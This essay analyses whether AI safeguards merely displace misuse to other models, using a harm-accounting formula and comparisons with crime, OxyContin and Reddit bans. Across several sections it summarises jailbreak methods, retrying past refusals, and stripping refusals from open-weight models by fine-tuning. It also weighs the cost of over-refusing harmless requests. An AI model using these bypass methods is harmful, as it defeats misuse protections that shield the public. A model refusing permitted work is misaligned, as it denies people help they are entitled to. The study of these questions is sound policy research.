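# When Making One AI Model Safer Makes the AI Ecosystem Less Safe

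## The claim and the background it needs

A safeguard is any measure a developer or host takes to stop people from misusing an AI model or to stop the model from causing harm on its own. Typical safeguards include training the model to decline dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking who holds an account. Developers mostly judge a safeguard by its effect on the model they apply it to. But someone whose request one model declines can try many others, including some that anyone can download and alter. The AI ecosystem is all the models people can use at a given time, together with their developers, hosts, users and attackers. A safeguard can work well on its own model and still do little to make the ecosystem safer, and the argument is that it can even make the ecosystem less safe.

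That argument has a strong form and a weak one. In the strong form, the safeguard backfires, meaning that more total harm occurs with it than would have occurred without it. In the weak form, the safeguard still does some good, but less than tests on its own model suggest, because some of the activity it blocks moves elsewhere. This movement is called displacement. The offset is the share of the safeguard's direct benefit that is lost to displacement and other side effects. If a filter stops a hundred fraudulent emails a day on one model and the fraudsters write thirty of them on another, the offset is 30 percent and the filter still prevents seventy emails a day. Backfire requires an offset above 100 percent, which is possible only if the displaced activity does more harm in its new place or the safeguard also causes new harm.

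The weak form is much easier to believe than the strong one, but an argument for the weak form does not establish the strong one. It is also a mistake to blame a safeguard for everything that happens outside its reach. A fraudster who used an unprotected model before the filter was introduced, and still uses it, adds nothing to the offset because the filter did not cause him to go there.

### Hosted models and open-weight models

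A language model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output for a given input. With a hosted model, the company keeps the weights on computers it controls, and people use the model through an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy.

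The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes finer degrees of openness. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own data) without giving them the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Most open-weight models are not fully open source, because their developers don't release the training data and code. Open weights are still useful because they let a hospital, for example, run a model without sending patients' data to anyone, or a small laboratory adapt a model it could never have afforded to train.

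### How safeguards work, and how people get past them

A model trained on a large part of the internet has absorbed dangerous material. Refusal training leaves most of that knowledge in place but changes how the model responds when someone asks for it. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. If the raters prefer a polite refusal over bomb-making instructions, the model learns to refuse. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they attack their own model and train it to withstand those attacks. At the ecosystem level, a refusal is any case in which a model or its filter declines a request, and many of those requests are harmless.

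Classifiers are separate programs, usually models themselves, that work outside the main model. An input classifier checks the user's request before the main model answers it. An output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it, so it can catch a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question. Hosts also watch accounts for signs of misuse across many requests and close those that misuse the model. Bengio and colleagues rate filters as very effective at reducing misuse, though filters need extra computing power and some attacks still get through. Hosts therefore tend to layer safeguards so that one catches what another misses.

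A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Some are crude, such as writing the request in Morse code or in a language that was scarce in the training data. Others split a harmful task into innocuous pieces. For example, a car thief might ask in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch and in another which wires have to touch. Current models resist most of the well-known tricks, but new ones keep appearing because developers need examples of an attack before they can train against it. In an update to the same series of reports, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) described one public exercise that collected over 60,000 successful attacks. Attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time against models released between April 2024 and July 2025.

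Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer needs many of the teacher's answers but doesn't need access to its weights. Some of a hosted model's ability can therefore pass into a model whose developer uses quite different safeguards, or none.

### Why safeguards come off a downloaded model

Anyone who runs a model on their own computer decides which programs run alongside it. Classifiers, monitoring and bans depend on someone controlling access to the model, and nobody does once the weights are public. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes this point in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

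A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, because that training is stored in the weights. But the same access that lets a hospital adapt a model also lets anyone remove its refusals by fine-tuning it on examples in which it complies. Fine-tuning isn't always necessary. When AISI tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, and the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

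Some researchers have tried to limit a model's dangerous knowledge instead of relying on refusals. "Unlearning" methods are meant to suppress this knowledge in a model that already has it, but Bengio and colleagues (2025) report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse them. Bengio and colleagues (2026) report that leaving dangerous material out of the training data prevents harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

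A developer also cannot take back an open-weight release. It can fix a hosted model for every user at once, but downloaded copies keep their flaws until their owners update them. Platforms such as Hugging Face, where developers publish models for download, can delete a harmful version, which deters many casual users but not determined ones. Most people have neither the skill nor the wish to strip a model's safeguards, but one person who has both can upload the result for everyone else. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered or trained so that it rarely refuses requests.

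### How far open-weight models lag behind

Users give up less by leaving a hosted model when the alternatives are good, and the best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones (whose weights are not public) in general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched the scores of the leading models of 3 December 2026 on a combined index of tests. The top open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. By then, the best closed model scored 368. Using a different index, Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards, in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), found an average lag of about four months between January and May, slightly more than in October 2025.

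The lag looks longer in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gives that estimate for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model of October. AISI had tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, in the summer and found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the later figure doesn't show that the gap has begun to widen again.

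All these numbers are somewhat doubtful. *How far behind are open models*, an undated comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers of open-weight models may be tuning them to the public tests; if so, the headline gaps are too small. A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability, because progress is uneven. Two closed models of April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded, and being a few months behind matters much more just after such a jump than just before it. The lag also matters more to some users than to others. Someone writing a persuasive scam email can do almost as well with a model three months out of date, but someone trying to break into a well-defended network may find it infeasible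 until open-weight models catch up.

### Why developers test one model at a time

A developer can change only its own models, and those are the models it has to answer for. Bengio and colleagues (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had frontier safety frameworks by November 2025. In these documents, a developer names the capabilities that would make its models dangerous and commits to safeguards for any model that reaches them. The law takes a similar approach, according to *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026). California requires large frontier developers to publish such frameworks, and the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, attack them in tests and report serious incidents.

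There is also a practical reason. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) points out that a single AI product often involves several companies. One supplies the model, another hosts it, and a third adds filters and builds the application. Each can generally see and control only its own part. The paper is about companies that contribute to the same product, but the problem must be worse between rivals. A developer's records show that its model refused a request, but not that the user pasted the same request into a competitor's model a minute later. So the results of ordinary safety testing, such as the share of harmful prompts a model refuses, describe only that model.

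### Whether safety belongs to the model at all

In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that this way of testing rests on a mistake, because whether an output is dangerous usually depends on context that the model cannot see. The malicious part of a phishing email, for example, is the attachment or the linked page, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails at all. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, where attacks arrive (in an email scanner, for instance), and that assessors should ask what a model adds to the risks people already face from other tools.

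They do allow exceptions. A model should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, for example, because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some measures work best on the model and others on the system or the setting around it, and that blanket statements either way don't help anyone choose between them. That seems right, and allowing exceptions comes close to conceding it.

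Later critics drew on system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in whole systems. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first International AI Safety Report, concludes that "AI models cannot be safe in isolation". *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) adds that many accidents happen while every part of a system is working as it should. If so, good results for one component do not show that the system is safe.

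In November 2026 Singhal restated the case, arguing that it comes down to confusing safety with security. In Singhal's terms, a model is secure if it stays within the limits its developer set, and a deployed system is safe if society will tolerate the risk that remains in the system as a whole. Under the frameworks, securing the model counts as making it safe. The "conscience fallacy" is the belief that a system is safe because someone has given its most visible part a conscience.

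Singhal's claim is about what the word "safety" should cover. He accepts that safeguards on models are necessary and treats how well they work as an open empirical question. This literature therefore supports the strong form of the displacement claim less than its titles suggest. It gives good reasons not to infer total harm from one model's test scores, which is most of what the weak form requires, but it does not show that a safeguard on one model increases total harm. The phishing example would hold even if only one AI model existed, because it depends on that model lacking context, whereas displacement requires a second model and a user willing to switch.

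## When displaced harm becomes a net increase

Total harm can still fall even if some of the people refused by one model switch to another. Simple arithmetic shows how bad the effects of switching would have to be before total harm rose, but it requires exact definitions, most of which come from fields that have studied similar problems for longer.

### Displacement, offset and backfire

The term displacement comes from research on crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, part of a guide for American police, uses it for crime that moves to another place, time, target, offence or method because of efforts to prevent it. If one burglar retires and another takes over his street, the guide calls this replacement rather than displacement, because nobody has adapted in order to keep offending.

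The same condition applies when activity moves from one AI model to another. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares how cheaply testers could jailbreak different companies' models, describes how terrorists stopped by one model's safeguards could shop around for a model that helps them. Displacement can also be harmless, as it usually is when a student takes a refused chemistry question to another chatbot.

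The offset is all the harm the safeguard adds, wherever it occurs, divided by the safeguard's direct benefit, which is the harm it prevents on its own model. Energy economists use much the same fraction and call it rebound. If cars become 5 percent more efficient but fuel use falls by only 2 percent because people drive more, the rebound is 60 percent.

Energy economists also use the word "backfire" for a rebound above 100 percent. William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal in this way. The University of Utah's *Rebound, Backfire, and the Jevons Paradox* reports that very few studies have argued for backfire and that economists today generally deride the idea. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a game-theoretic model, applies the term to AI regulation that leaves safety lower than no regulation would have.

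### What would have happened without the safeguard

Comparing harm before and after a safeguard is not enough to show the safeguard's effect, because harm may have been rising or falling anyway. Guerette (2009) explains this problem for police projects in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, using hypothetical figures. Crimes fall from 200 to 100 in the area where the police act. They rise from 100 to 150 in one nearby area and fall from 75 to 50 in another, so there are 75 fewer crimes overall. The fall in the second nearby area is an example of diffusion of benefits, in which prevention also reduces crime in places it did not target.

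Guerette recommends adding a control area, similar to the others but beyond the project's influence, to show what would have happened without the project. Suppose crime there fell by 10 percent. The expected number of crimes in the three areas without the project would then be 337.5, down from 375. The police recorded 300, so the project prevented 37.5 crimes, half as many as the simple comparison suggested.

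An AI safeguard has backfired if it leads to more total harm than releasing the same model, at the same time and to the same people, without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the safeguard, and good control groups are scarce because a model's users can generally use its competitors too. This definition still excludes two things that people easily confuse with backfiring.

A filter can simply fail. If anyone can get past it with a prompt copied from a forum, harm stays about where it would have been without the filter. The developer has wasted its money and may have misled its customers, but total harm is higher only if the filter does damage of its own, for instance by refusing harmless requests or by making people who trust it careless.

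The other is leakage from a capable model. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) shows that people can use a well-protected model's harmless answers to make an open-weight model more dangerous. The added danger comes from making the protected model available, not from its safeguard, because the same model without one would presumably leak at least as much.

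*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk from an AI assistant low. The developer estimates yearly harm in three scenarios: with no assistant, with an assistant that answers everything, and with a protected assistant. Each estimate multiplies the number of misuse attempts by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage a success causes. This calculation helps to separate the effect of releasing the assistant from the effect of its safeguards. Suppose the three totals are 2, 20 and 5 units of harm. Releasing the protected assistant adds 3 units, but its safeguards prevent 15. Someone who looks only at the 3 could wrongly conclude that the safeguards backfired.

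The same calculation has no term for users who switch models. It assumes a fixed number of attempts per year. It also assumes that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected assistant, but spend extra time getting past the safeguards. A real attacker might instead give up after an hour and switch to a different model.

### The accounting

Adding the missing pieces gives a formula for the change in total harm that a safeguard causes:

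change in harm = −N·hA + s·N·hB + M·c + E

N is the number of harmful attempts that the safeguard turns away over some period, such as a year. hA is the expected harm per attempt if the model had answered. For example, if one attempt in a hundred would have caused one unit of harm and the rest none, hA is 0.010. N·hA is the direct benefit, with a minus sign because it reduces harm.

Some of the people turned away take their attempts to another model. The share of attempts that move is s, and their average harm there is hB.

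M is the number of harmless requests that the safeguard refuses, and c is the average harm from refusing one. Most of these refusals only annoy the user, which doesn't count as harm here, but some do cause harm, such as when an engineer can't get help with a security flaw and attackers find it first. E covers indirect effects, such as changes in how other developers behave. It is positive if a rival relaxes its own checks in response, and negative if rivals copy the safeguard, which is the AI counterpart of diffusion of benefits.

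If the total is negative, the safeguard has reduced harm. The offset is the sum of the last three terms divided by N·hA, so it exceeds 100 percent exactly when the total is above zero. The offset is undefined when N is zero, as with a filter that stops no misuse, because there is no direct benefit to offset. Such a filter can still raise total harm if it refuses many harmless requests.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a similar balance in a mathematical model of whether to publish an AI model's weights. If a developer publishes weights with removable safeguards, sophisticated attackers remove them and lose nothing. The safeguards still deter some casual misuse, but they also hinder people who use the model for defence. On these two counts, they reduce harm only if the misuse they deter would have done more damage than the lost defensive work would have prevented. Commey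 recommends measuring the two effects separately. A test that reports only the misuse a safeguard blocks leaves out M·c.

### Why switching alone cannot cause a backfire

Setting M·c and E to zero isolates the effect of displacing malicious users. The change in harm is then N × (s·hB − hA). Since s cannot exceed 1, this is positive only if hB is greater than hA. So if the alternative model is no more harmful per attempt, displacing malicious users cannot by itself increase total harm. At worst, every attempt moves to an equally harmful model and total harm stays the same.

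A slightly more harmful alternative raises total harm only if nearly everyone switches. Total harm rises only when hB is more than 1/s times hA. If 60 percent of attempts move, each one must do at least two-thirds more harm than it would have done on the original model. If 10 percent move, each must do over ten times as much.

This result depends on hB including all the harm that replaces a blocked attempt. Someone who would have sent one batch of scam emails through a hosted model might send five through a model on his own computer, where nobody limits how much he uses it. hB must then include the harm from all five batches.

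Averages can also mislead, because the people who switch are not a random sample. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 attempts come from determined attackers and would have caused 0.08 units of harm each on the original model, while the other 900 would have caused 2 units in total. The average, hA, is 0.010. If only the determined attackers switch, and each of their attempts causes 0.06 units on the second model, the displaced harm is 6 units and the direct benefit is 10, so total harm falls. Yet hB is six times hA, which could be mistaken for strong evidence of a backfire even though each displaced attempt does less harm than it would have done on the original model. The number of people who switch is also a poor guide to the offset, which is 60 percent here although only 10 percent of attempts moved.

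Commey's model assumes such a pattern, in which well-resourced attackers can find substitutes for an AI model that its developer withholds, but opportunists mostly cannot. The assumption about opportunists looks doubtful for misuse such as scam emails, which doesn't require the newest models.

The model also shows why the length of a study matters. Its baseline rates imply that 61 percent of sophisticated attackers and 50 percent of defenders would find an adequate substitute within a year, though Commey chose these rates for illustration and did not estimate them from data. If substitution takes months, a study that measures s in the week after a new filter goes live will probably underestimate it.

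### How a weaker model could do more harm

Criminologists call displacement benign when the displaced crime does less harm than the original, and malign when it does more. The harm from an attempt that moves to another AI model depends on both that model's capability and whether anyone notices the attempt. Capability alone might make most displacement benign, because people who leave a leading model usually have to settle for a less capable one.

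Besides refusing requests, the hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues suspends users who repeatedly make suspicious ones, then warns them and finally bans them. In the most serious cases, human reviewers report them to the authorities. Nobody suspends, warns, bans or reports a person who runs a downloaded model at home.

Suppose that, without intervention, an attempt at misuse causes 0.020 units of harm on a hosted model and 0.015 on a weaker downloaded one. If the host would catch half of the misusers it answered before they did any damage, hA falls to 0.010 while hB stays at 0.015, so an attempt does more harm on the weaker model. Even then, refusals increase total harm only if more than two-thirds of the attempts move to the downloaded model. If 60 percent move, refusals backfire only if the host could have caught more than 55 percent of its misusers, which seems a lot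 to expect.

The argument also depends on which safeguard is removed. It holds for a refusal filter on a service whose host would monitor accounts anyway, because without the filter the attackers would have stayed where the host could catch them. But removing the monitoring as well raises hA back to 0.020 and makes the downloaded model the less harmful of the two again, so the argument no longer holds. Anyone who says that "safeguards" drive attackers to places where nobody is watching should specify which safeguard they mean.

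### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a safeguard blocks 1,000 harmful attempts that would have caused an average of 0.010 units of harm each, so its direct benefit is 10 units. Sixty percent of the attempts move to a weaker model, where each causes 0.004 units. This adds back 2.4 units, an offset of 24 percent, so total harm falls by 7.6 units.

The safeguard also refuses 50,000 harmless requests, and each refusal causes an average of 0.0001 units of harm. This adds 5 units, bringing the change in harm to −2.6 and the offset to 74 percent. If other developers and attackers then respond in ways that add 4 units, the change becomes +1.4 and the offset rises to 114 percent, which means the safeguard has backfired.

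Displacement of attackers contributes to this result but could not have produced it alone. Without the 2.4 units of displaced harm, the final total would have been −1.0.

The table shows how far each input must move, with the others fixed, for the safeguard to stop reducing harm. It starts from the total of −2.6, before anyone else responded.

| Input | Value in the example | Break-even value | Change needed |
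|---|---|---|---|
| hA, harm per attempt on the safeguarded model | 0.010 | 0.0074 | −26% |
| N, harmful attempts turned away | 1,000 | about 658 | −34% |
| M, harmless requests refused | 50,000 | 76,000 | +52% |
| c, harm per harmless request refused | 0.0001 | 0.000152 | +52% |
| hB, harm per attempt on the other model | 0.004 | 0.0083 | +108% |
| s, share of attempts that move | 60% | none | a backfire is impossible |
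| E, indirect effects | 0 | 2.6 | a quarter of the direct benefit |

hA needs the smallest proportional change to make the safeguard backfire, but an error in c is the more likely cause in practice, because probably no one can estimate c to within 52 percent. It averages a huge number of trivial refusals and perhaps a handful of serious ones, and the formula multiplies any error in it by 50,000. If the true value is 0.0002 instead of 0.0001, the safeguard backfires even if other developers and attackers don't respond to it.

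E is just as hard to estimate, and even its sign is uncertain. If rivals copied the safeguard and this prevented 5 units of harm, the total would fall from −2.6 to −7.6, offsetting all the harm from the refused harmless requests.

The share of attackers who switch, however, cannot change the sign by itself in this example. Even if all of them switched, the total would stay negative, at −1.0. This is a problem for the most familiar version of the backfire argument, in which attackers simply go elsewhere.

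The balance between harmful and harmless refusals also suggests that a safeguard is most likely to backfire when each harmful attempt it blocks would have done little harm. With E at zero and the example's other values, the safeguard refuses 50 harmless requests for every harmful one, and it backfires once c exceeds about 1.5 percent of hA. A filter against biological weapons blocks attempts that would rarely succeed but could kill a great many people, so hA is large. Refusals of harmless requests would have to do serious damage to outweigh it, for example by delaying work on vaccines. A filter against mildly bad advice prevents little harm per refusal, so far less damage from wrongful refusals would cancel its benefit.

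Real numbers are harder to get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evidence on how well safeguards work across diverse real-world uses is limited, and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose. A host can estimate N and M by counting its refusals and sampling them, but its records don't cover s and hB. There may be no records for a model run on someone's own computer.

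### Safeguards that postpone failure

The argument so far assumes that the model exists, but a safeguard can also affect which models exist. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper releases an assistant only if it estimates that the risk is below a set threshold. Good safeguards may therefore be the reason a powerful model is released at all. Without them, the developer might withhold the model rather than release it unprotected.

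A different kind of backfire is possible even with a single AI system and nobody switching. In "AI safety: A climb to Armageddon?", Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) compare AI development to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Giving her chalk helps her climb, so she falls from higher up. Their argument has four premises: a safety failure will certainly occur; the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be; safety measures increase the power we should expect it to have at that point; and we shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse. The best objection is that a worse first failure need not mean more harm overall. They discuss a case in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times deadlier, but you should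 obviously save it. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but reply that later AI disasters may not be fixed in advance as the terrorist's attacks are. An early disaster might lead to precautions that prevent a larger one, or a good safety record might attract funding that brings the larger one forward. Both are possible, but the argument then depends on how people would respond to accidents and safety records, which the premises alone cannot settle.

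Two of the same philosophers later made a related argument about early disasters. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that accidents could persuade the public to support a ban on research into more powerful AI, so preventing accidents might make a ban less likely. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, object that preventing small accidents also teaches people how to prevent large ones, and that a serious warning may not come in time. They also doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never happen or may prove unnecessary. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they want people to make political use of accidents that happen, but do not support causing or allowing them. On that reading, the proposal gives developers no reason to leave out a safeguard.

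## Measured displacement in crime, drugs and online platforms

Researchers have measured displacement more successfully in crime, drug use and online communities than between AI models. Most of the displacement they found was partial. The main exception involved a painkiller redesigned to prevent misuse. The redesign seems to have replaced one kind of death with another and may eventually have increased total deaths.

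### Crime

Situational crime prevention makes particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding, for example with better locks or street lighting. The usual objection is that criminals will move elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers tested this objection in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), a review of 102 evaluations. The evaluations yielded 574 observations, since one project could displace crime in several ways. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the observations, and the opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, in 27 percent.

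The 26 percent figure counts observations rather than crimes, so it doesn't mean that displacement offset 26 percent of the reduction in crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which reproduces the numbers in its police guide, explains that two reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. It recommends using the results as a general guide. Guerette and Bowers had only 13 studies from which to estimate the size of the effect. In those studies, when crime moved to other places, it usually rose there by less than it had fallen in the target area.

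*Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), a later review, pooled studies of police work concentrated in small areas and found a similar pattern. Crime fell in those areas on average. The changes nearby were not statistically significant, but they tended towards diffusion, meaning that the benefits spread to surrounding areas.

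Crime can fall in neighboring areas because some offenders, unsure where the extra patrols stop, avoid a wider area than the police are covering. This diffusion probably happens less with AI. A burglar risks arrest by testing whether the next street is patrolled, but someone refused by one chatbot can try the same request on another and usually find out in seconds whether it will comply. Diffusion seems more likely for account bans and reports to the police, because users can't easily tell which hosts use them.

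Crime studies may also miss some displacement, since evaluators mostly look for it nearby and won't notice a burglar who starts driving to another city. Distance doesn't stop someone with an internet connection from switching to another hosted model.

### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases a large dose of the opioid oxycodone over twelve hours. People who misused it could get the whole dose at once by crushing the tablet and snorting or injecting it. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a version that turned gummy when crushed. Like a well-designed AI safeguard, the new tablet was supposed to block a dangerous use and leave the intended one alone. Self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014.

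Over the same years, deaths from heroin, a similar but illegal drug, rose steeply. Two groups of economists studied whether the new tablet caused the increase.

*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared American states. If the new tablet drove people to heroin, the effect should have been largest where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Before the change, past-year misuse ranged from 0.26 percent of people in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island. These rates had almost no correlation with heroin deaths before 2010, but afterwards heroin deaths rose faster in the states where misuse had been more common. By 2013, each additional percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people.

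Alpert and colleagues then estimated what would have happened in a state with no OxyContin misuse. The national heroin death rate rose by 101 percent between 2010 and 2013, but their model predicts a rise of only 21 percent without the new tablet. By this estimate, the new tablet caused as much as 80 percent of the increase. This estimate is less certain than the comparison between states because no state had zero misuse.

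*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) relied on timing instead. A statistical test showed that the trend in heroin deaths most likely changed in September 2010, one month after Purdue switched to the reformulated tablets. Oxycodone shipments stopped rising in the same quarter as the switch, but shipments of seven other opioids showed no significant downward break. If doctors had just become more cautious about all opioids, those drugs should have been affected too.

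Some medical researchers objected that heroin use was already growing before 2010. Alpert and colleagues agree that deaths had risen slowly since 2007, but point out that this doesn't explain why the trend changed so sharply in 2010. A more serious rival explanation is Florida's crackdown on "pill mills", clinics that sold opioids to almost anyone, including many people from other states. Florida received a quarter of the country's oxycodone shipments in 2009, and the authorities closed many of the clinics over the next two years.

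Evans and colleagues found that heroin deaths rose 4.5-fold between August 2010 and the end of 2014 in the states that probably depended on Florida's clinics, and 3.5-fold in other states. They conclude that the crackdown on those clinics explains at most a quarter of the increase in the first group. Alpert and colleagues got much the same result when they left Florida out of their analysis. The new tablet therefore looks like the main cause of the shift to heroin, though probably not the only one.

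A shift to heroin counts as a backfire only if total harm increases. Alpert and colleagues detected no change in total overdose deaths over the first three years. Their estimates lean towards an increase but are too imprecise to rule out a decrease. Evans and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that one heroin death replaced each opioid death prevented. Their abstract states this as fact, which the test does not establish. Both sets of results are consistent with an offset of around 100 percent, but also with one somewhat higher or lower.

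The effect also depended on how easily people could get heroin. Evans and colleagues grouped states by how much oxycodone they had received before the change and by their number of heroin deaths, a rough measure of heroin's availability. Where both were high, combined deaths from opioids and heroin grew slightly faster after the change. Where oxycodone was common but heroin was scarce, they grew more slowly. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, and the safeguard seems to have saved lives only in the second group.

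Heroin is also more dangerous. In a rough calculation, Evans and colleagues put the yearly risk of a fatal overdose at 0.15 percent for people who use painkillers recreationally and 0.5 percent for people who use heroin. If those averages applied to the people who switched, deaths would rise once more than 30 percent of those deterred from painkillers took up heroin instead. The difference in risk helps explain how total deaths could hold steady even if, as Evans and colleagues believe, fewer people were misusing either kind of drug.

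In 2020 a panel of advisers to the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator, reviewed the evidence on the new tablet. The panel thought it had reduced snorting and injecting, but found no good evidence of less abuse overall or fewer overdoses, according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *Revamped OxyContin hasn't curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say* (2020). One member called the quality of the evidence "fairly poor". The economists didn't find a net saving of lives either.

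Both groups of economists acknowledged that the new tablet might do better in the long run by preventing people from starting to misuse OxyContin. Later evidence suggests that it did worse. *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a follow-up study by Powell and Pacula. Between 2009 and 2017, the rate of fatal overdoses grew by 27 per 100,000 people in the ten worst-affected states and by less than one in the ten least affected. Powell and Pacula attribute this difference to the reformulation, and find that it increased overall overdose rates in places where people had misused OxyContin. They argue that it stimulated illegal drug markets, through which the far stronger opioid fentanyl later spread.

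If they are right, the offset eventually exceeded 100 percent, at least in those places. That took years, and a study that stopped in 2013 would have missed it. But it is harder to separate the effect of one tablet from other changes in the drug market over a longer period.

### Communities banned from Reddit

Reddit is a website with thousands of forums run by users. In 2017 it banned r/Incels, a forum for men who believed they would always be lonely because of their looks. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum supporting Donald Trump, from posting. Organisers of both forums set up their own websites and encouraged members to follow. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) compared posts on each forum in the 120 days before Reddit acted with posts on the forum's new website in the 120 days after.

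Both communities shrank. Daily posts fell by 55 percent for The_Donald and 73 percent for Incels relative to the earlier average, and fewer newcomers joined. The average member of each new website posted more than before, but only because casual members had dropped out. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked for identical usernames on Reddit and the new websites. The people they matched had already been unusually active on Reddit, and on average they posted less after they moved. In both communities, the most active quarter cut their posting by roughly three quarters.

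Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used software to rate the toxicity of posts that mentioned one of the community's usual targets, such as leftists for The_Donald or feminism for Incels. On The_Donald's new website, the share of these posts rated toxic rose by 42 percent. It also rose by about 32 percent among matched users who had written toxic posts both before and after the move, so the departure of milder members can't fully explain the increase. They suggest that Reddit's moderators had been holding down toxicity on The_Donald. Toxicity in the Incels community did not change significantly.

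Under the backfire condition, The_Donald, with 45 percent of its posts left, would have to do more than 2.2 times as much harm per post for total harm to rise. Incels, with 27 percent left, would have to do more than 3.7 times as much. A 42 percent rise in toxicity is well short of either threshold. If that rise applied to every post on The_Donald's new website, the number of toxic posts would still have fallen by more than a third.

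But toxic posts are a poor measure of harm. A small group that becomes more extreme might plan violence or harassment that a larger, ruder one would not. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say the link between their measures and real-world harm is unclear. They also followed each community to only one website, although r/Braincels, another Reddit forum, reportedly became popular after the ban on r/Incels. Displacement was therefore probably larger than they measured. Two communities are also too few to show what usually happens.

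### How far AI resembles these cases

When a hosted model refuses a request, the user has good substitutes for most purposes, including rival hosted models and open-weight models a few months behind. This makes AI similar to the states where heroin was easy to find. But heroin was deadlier than the painkiller it replaced, while a substitute AI model is usually no more capable than the one that refused. The substitute's main added danger is the lack of monitoring.

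Some tasks need the newest models, and for these tasks the closer comparison is with the states where heroin was scarce. A safeguard could prevent a good deal of harm, though perhaps only for a few months. A capable open-weight model is available everywhere on the day its developer releases it, whereas heroin did not become easy to buy in every state at once.

The people involved differ too. Opioid users who stop abruptly go through withdrawal, which gives them a strong reason to look for a replacement. Evans and colleagues cite a survey of people in treatment for OxyContin abuse, in which about a third said they had switched drugs in response to the new tablet. Around 70 percent of those who switched chose heroin. Even in this group, most people didn't report switching, though some presumably kept swallowing the tablets whole or found a way to defeat the new design. Few people who misuse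 AI have anything like a physical dependence on it. A professional fraudster may be just as persistent because his income depends on fraud, but someone who asks a chatbot for help with a scam on a whim is more like the opportunists whom a better lock discourages.

The comparison with crime is weakest on the effort needed to switch. A burglar has to learn a new area, and a painkiller user has to find a dealer, although by 2010 some heroin sellers took orders by telephone and delivered to the suburbs. Copying a request into another chatbot takes less than a minute, so even an opportunist may do it. Switching to an open-weight model at home should be less common because it requires more skill and suitable hardware. Displacement between hosted models is probably higher than the low levels found in studies of crime.

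The Reddit bans are a misleading comparison for a different reason. A forum is worth little without its other members, so each person who stayed behind made the new website less attractive to the rest, whereas a language model works just as well for one user as for a million. But the communities that moved also lost the newcomers who used to come across them on Reddit. Something similar may happen with AI, because many people who would try a harmful request on a familiar chatbot have probably never heard of an uncensored model.

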